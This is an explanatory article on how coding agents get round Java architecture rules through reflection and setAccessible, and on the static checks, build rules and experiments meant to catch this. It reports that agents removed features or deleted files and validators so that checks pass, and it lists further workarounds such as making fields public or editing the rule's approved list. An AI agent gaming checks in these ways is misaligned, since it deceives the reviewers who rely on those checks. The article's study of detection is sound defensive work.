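New violations were rare. After the rules were written, 7,480 commits changed code that the rules covered, and the researchers confirmed that 14 of them added a forbidden import:

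| Commits | Number | Added a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a visible trace of an agent | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Others | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The difference is not statistically significant. When the researchers compared commits within the same project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. Some of the other commits also involved agents that left no obvious trace.

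These low rates don't show that agents obey written rules, because most commits probably had no reason to use a forbidden import. The rates also leave out reflection workarounds, because the program checked only import statements.

### Why an import checker misses reflection

Since the correct version of `Transfer` also depends on `Account`, a checker that reads only imports would treat it and the reflective version alike.

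Reflection can also hide the dependency altogether. Suppose the bank's rules forbid `Transfer` to import `Account`, and the agent writes this:

```java
public boolean approve(Object account, int amount)
        throws ReflectiveOperationException {
    Class<?> type = Class.forName("bank.accounts.Account");
    Field field = type.getDeclaredField("balance");
    field.setAccessible(true);
    return amount <= field.getInt(account);
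}
```

The file now imports only Java's own `Field` class. `"bank.accounts.Account"` is ordinary text, and Java doesn't look for a class of that name until the line runs. An import checker therefore has no `Account` import to compare with its list of forbidden classes.

The context-file study acknowledges this gap. It excluded anything a program loads while running and told its reviewers to do the same. *Known Limitations (Caveats)*, part of the documentation for a plugin that looks for unused Java libraries, similarly warns that the plugin may report a library as unused when the program loads it through `Class.forName()`. Tools can miss ordinary dependencies too. In a benchmark cited in the context-file study, ten architecture checkers found 77% of the dependencies on average.

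A more thorough tool can read the strings. JetBrains' *Reflective access* describes inspections that report reflective references to fields and methods that don't exist. If the owner of `Account` renamed `balance`, such an inspection could flag the outdated string in `Transfer` before a payment failed. The tool must be able to determine the name from the code, which it often can't do if the program assembles the name from pieces or reads it from a file.

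It is easier to look for the call to `setAccessible`, which appears in the code whatever the strings contain.

### Static-analysis warnings

PMD, a free analysis tool for Java, has a rule called `AvoidAccessibilityAlteration` that does this. It would flag the call in `Transfer`. The rule ignores `setAccessible(false)`, which restores the access check. It also ignores calls inside a `PrivilegedAction`, a wrapper from Java's old security system that PMD treats as a sign of deliberate use. Because that system is being phased out, PMD now recommends marking deliberate cases with an annotation such as `@SuppressWarnings`.

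SonarQube's rule S3011 does much the same. According to a reply on Sonar's forum, it easily finds `setAccessible(true)`. SonarSource has another rule for records, whose fields reflection can't overwrite. AdaCore's *Reflection Modifies Member Accessibility (C#)* describes a similar check for C# in the analysis tool CodeSonar.

These rules also flag harmless code. In *S3011 on a local field*, Tisserant reported a warning about a class that set its own fields by reflection. Sonar's representative agreed that this didn't violate encapsulation and that the rule was misleading there. But he pointed out that writing directly to a field skips any validation in the method that normally sets it, as with `EvenCounter`.

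PMD's rule would give the same warning for a serializer as for `Transfer`, so someone still has to judge whether the use is justified. The rule can also miss workarounds. Its pattern doesn't match `trySetAccessible()`, a method similar to `setAccessible` that was added in JDK 9. It also wouldn't flag code that calls a helper such as Spring's `ReflectionTestUtils`, because the call to `setAccessible` is inside Spring.

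A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Hasan and colleagues found that projects merged many agent-written changes without discussion even though the changes added quality warnings.

### A rule that fails the build

A team can make such a warning block the merge. ArchUnit, a free Java library, checks a program's compiled code against rules that developers write as unit tests, so a violation fails the build. A typical rule forbids classes in a `service` package from using classes in a `controller` package. ArchUnit's current version, 1.4.2, came out in April 2026, and there is also a version for C#.

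ArchUnit's general syntax can express a ban on `setAccessible` outside an approved list of packages:

```java
@AnalyzeClasses(packages = "bank",
                importOptions = DoNotIncludeTests.class)
class AccessRules {
    @ArchTest
    static final ArchRule NO_ACCESS_OVERRIDES = noClasses()
        .that().resideOutsideOfPackages("bank.json..", "bank.plugins..")
        .should().callMethodWhere(
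            target(nameMatching("setAccessible|trySetAccessible"))
                .and(target(owner(assignableTo(AccessibleObject.class)))))
        .because("other code must use the class's public methods");
}
```

The rule covers the bank's own code except its tests. The approved list consists of the two named packages, one for saving objects as text and one for loading plug-ins. `AccessibleObject` is the parent of Java's classes for reflective fields, methods and constructors, so the rule covers all three. When the rule fails, ArchUnit prints the rule's full text and the class and line of each violation. For `Transfer`, the agent would see which line to change and that it should look for a public method.

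The rule will sometimes reject acceptable code:

- a class that uses reflection on its own private members, as in Tisserant's example, but with a call to `setAccessible`;
- a call to `setAccessible(false)`, because the rule doesn't look at the argument;
- a serializer that someone moves to a new package without updating the list;
- a documented stopgap for a library class that has no suitable public method.

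Projects that already ban reflection have a way to approve exceptions. Apache Lucene, a search library, used forbidden-apis, a tool that scans compiled classes for banned calls, to add a ready-made set of reflection bans to its build. Lucene's *Annotation Interface SuppressForbidden* describes a marker that exempts a class, method or field and must include a reason. ArchUnit's *Annotation Interface MayResolveTypesViaReflection* does the same for reflection in ArchUnit's own code. An agent that adds an exemption has to include the reason in the changed lines, where a reviewer can judge it.

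The check runs quickly. A build log from Apache Any23, a Java project, shows forbidden-apis scanning 266 class files in 0.4 seconds and stopping the build over one call to `setAccessible`. Maintaining the list and dealing with old code take most of the effort. If the bank's program already contains a dozen such calls, the new rule will stop the build on its first day unless the team records them as exceptions.

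### Refusal at run time

If `Account` is in its own closed module, Java blocks reflective access to it from `Transfer`, a helper or Spring, even if the code gives the class name as a string. The module boundary is therefore a stronger check than a search for particular calls.

The runtime check also acts later than a build rule, which can find the line without running it. The agent sees the exception immediately if it runs a test that calls `approve`. Otherwise, the first failure may occur during a customer's payment.

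An agent that searches for the error message is also likely to find advice on lifting the restriction. *JDK 16+ access exceptions*, in the documentation for the Kotlin testing library MockK, gives an extra command-line argument as the solution.

### Turning written rules into checks

Someone has to write a rule like the ArchUnit one for every convention a team wants to enforce. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool from March 2026 that generates such checks from a context file. The tool first determines what each instruction applies to. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites each instruction as a self-contained rule and sorts it by type, and a coding agent writes a check for it. Some checks intercept forbidden commands before they run, while others search the code or a map of its dependencies.

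A few rules are too vague for an ordinary program to check. The context file for Microsoft's VS Code editor contains one that closely resembles an access rule. It bars components from using each other's storage keys and requires them to go through a "proper API" instead. Enforcing it requires knowing which component owns each key, so ContextCov uses a language model for the check and issues only a warning. A ban on `setAccessible` would be simple enough to enforce strictly, but ContextCov's built-in parsers don't cover Java.

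Sharma tested the tool on 300 issues from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The projects' old versions had no context files, so a language model wrote them from contributor guides and configuration files. Every agent received the file. One group got no further help, another got feedback from a language model that compared each patch with the file, and a third got feedback from ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

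| Help for the agent | Patches with no violation | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and a language model's feedback | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

When agents had only the context file, the checks flagged a third of their patches for breaking at least one rule. The checks didn't make the agents worse at fixing the issues, and may have helped. The checks took an average of 28 seconds per issue, compared with 134 for the language model.

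The 88.3% is probably too favourable, because the agents had up to five chances to correct problems found by the same checks that graded their patches. The checks were also sometimes wrong. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, 83% were genuine.

The 50.3% is also doubtful. Sharma reports the same figures for ContextCov's checks on these patches as for the language model's own judgement, with 151 patches without a violation and an average of 1.01 violations. If the figures come from the language model, they aren't comparable with the other two rows.

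### Whether agents repair what a check finds

An agent can respond to a failed check by fixing the code or by getting the check to pass without fixing it. In November 2026, Wynter's *Fixed or Deleted?* tested which agents do, using 30 small pull requests to ten open-source projects in five languages, including Java. Five of the pull requests were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most defects broke project rules, such as bans on printing to the console in service code and on importing a web route into the data layer. None of her examples involves reflection.

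Three of Anthropic's models worked on every pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. When working alone, they had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. The checker gave them the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished patch. They could also make a second attempt if problems remained. Wynter works with CodeAssure Labs, which develops and sells the checker.

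A run counted as repaired only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the pull request's new feature was still there.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

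The largest model, working alone, removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs. The planted defect was often in a file the pull request had added, so deleting the file removed the defect too. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have given this model 80%.

When the models failed to repair code, it was mostly because they didn't know the rules. Without findings, they repaired 44 of 45 runs with defects visible in the code itself, but only 37 of 135 with broken architecture rules. With findings, they repaired 121 of those 135. Repairs counted even if the code didn't compile. The medium model with findings repaired twice as many runs as the largest model without them, at $0.17 per change compared with $0.91, excluding licences.

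But the experiment can't show that a checker works better than a well-written context file, because Wynter didn't test agents that had all the rules in writing but no checker. Some projects had their own context files, but these covered only part of the rules. She had also set up CodeAssure with the types of rule that the defects broke, and real projects' rules may be less complete. The results of each run are public, but outsiders need a confidentiality agreement to see the agents' changes and the exact scoring rules.

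Agents can also rely on a checker too much. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a new argument, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole defect every time without CodeAssure. A warning about `setAccessible` could similarly lead an agent to replace the reflection with a new `getBalance()` method, which would clear the warning but leave the wrong approval in place. A message that named `available()` would be more useful.

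On the five correct pull requests, the agents working alone changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, while those with the checker never did. This may be partly because the agents working alone were told to look for problems, while those with the checker were told only to fix reported findings.

#### Copilot and free tools

Wynter also gave two of the models review comments from GitHub Copilot, in its default setup. The small model's repair rate was 32% with the comments and 26% without them, which was not a significant difference, and the medium model's was 46% in both cases. Copilot can take a project's own rules as custom instructions, but Wynter didn't write any, and Copilot reviewed each run only once. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a general review rarely finds violations of project-specific rules.

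Nine free analysis tools, including PMD, SonarQube and Semgrep, together found 8 of the 31 defects when run without project-specific rules. The Rust compiler and its companion tool alone found six of those eight. Free tools may still flag `Transfer`, because PMD and SonarQube already have rules about reflection, but they would need a custom rule to check that a payment respects holds.

### Design measures

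Checks work better if the correct code is also easy to write. The bank can provide `available()`, or the safer `pay(amount)`, and put a comment next to `balance` that explains why it isn't the amount a customer can spend. An agent that opened `Account` would then find both the method and the reason for it. However, the owner can't easily change a public method once other code calls it, and some public methods would make mistakes more likely. For example, `getBalance()` would make the mistaken approval easier to write.

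Narrow visibility means giving code access only to what it needs. The bank could keep `Account`'s fields private and move the class into its own module. It could also require the class's owners to approve any change to an access modifier or module declaration. Congdon's audit shows the need for such approval, since a one-line visibility change had opened some of his team's APIs. Narrow visibility slows development because developers have to wait for approval and libraries that need reflection require explicit permission. It also causes more access errors, which give agents more occasions to look for a workaround.

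Neither measure checks the amount, so the bank also needs a test with a hold, preferably written by someone other than the author of `Transfer`, as the forum reviewer advised. Someone who knew about holds could write the test from the requirements before reading `Transfer`, and would be more likely to include the payment of 90. This takes the time of another person who understands accounts.

A second agent would be cheaper, but it too should write its tests from the requirements, because tests written from the finished code could repeat the first agent's mistake. Code that got the right answer by reflection would pass even a good test, but the build rule would catch it because it still calls `setAccessible`.

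### Stricter rules and new workarounds

One objection to strict rules is that agents will find another way round them, possibly a worse one. Wynter's experiment gives this some support. CodeAssure normally reports an agent that deletes a new file, but she repeated the runs with that check turned off. The small model then removed the feature in 19 runs, compared with 13 when it had no findings. The medium model removed it in 29, about as often as when it worked alone.

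Turning on the deletion check greatly reduced removals, but the check didn't cover every kind. In two Python pull requests, code that defined data formats broke a layering rule by importing from the service layer. Across all conditions, 21 repairs kept the file and corrected the layering by deleting the forbidden import, but they also deleted the validator, so nothing checked the data.

An agent that ran into the bank's ban on `setAccessible` would have several alternatives:

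| Next workaround | Does the ArchUnit rule catch it? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Make `balance` public | No | Approval by the owners of `Account` |
| Call a reflective helper in `bank.json` | No | A rule on which classes may use the helper |
| Use `MethodHandles.privateLookupIn`, another way to reach private members | No | A longer list of banned calls, or a module boundary |
| Add `Transfer`'s package to the approved list | No, because this changes the rule | Rule files that the agent can't edit |
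| Add `getBalance()` and compare the payment with it | No | A test with a hold |

Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only for the agents, which would prevent the fourth of these. The others need separate defences, and each defence adds some work for developers with a legitimate reason to make such a change.

Still, blocking a bad solution often led the agents to a good one. With the deletion check on, the planted defects disappeared about as often as before, but more runs kept the feature. For the medium model, the share of runs that kept the feature and compiled rose from 70% to 90%. The largest model gained less, partly because some of its rewrites didn't compile, and its gain could have been due to chance.

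The agents in that experiment could follow the rule and keep the feature. If `Account` had no method that factored in holds, and the agent couldn't add one, a ban on reflection would leave the agent with no good way to finish `Transfer`. The context file should allow the agent to leave the task unfinished and ask the owners of `Account` for a method.
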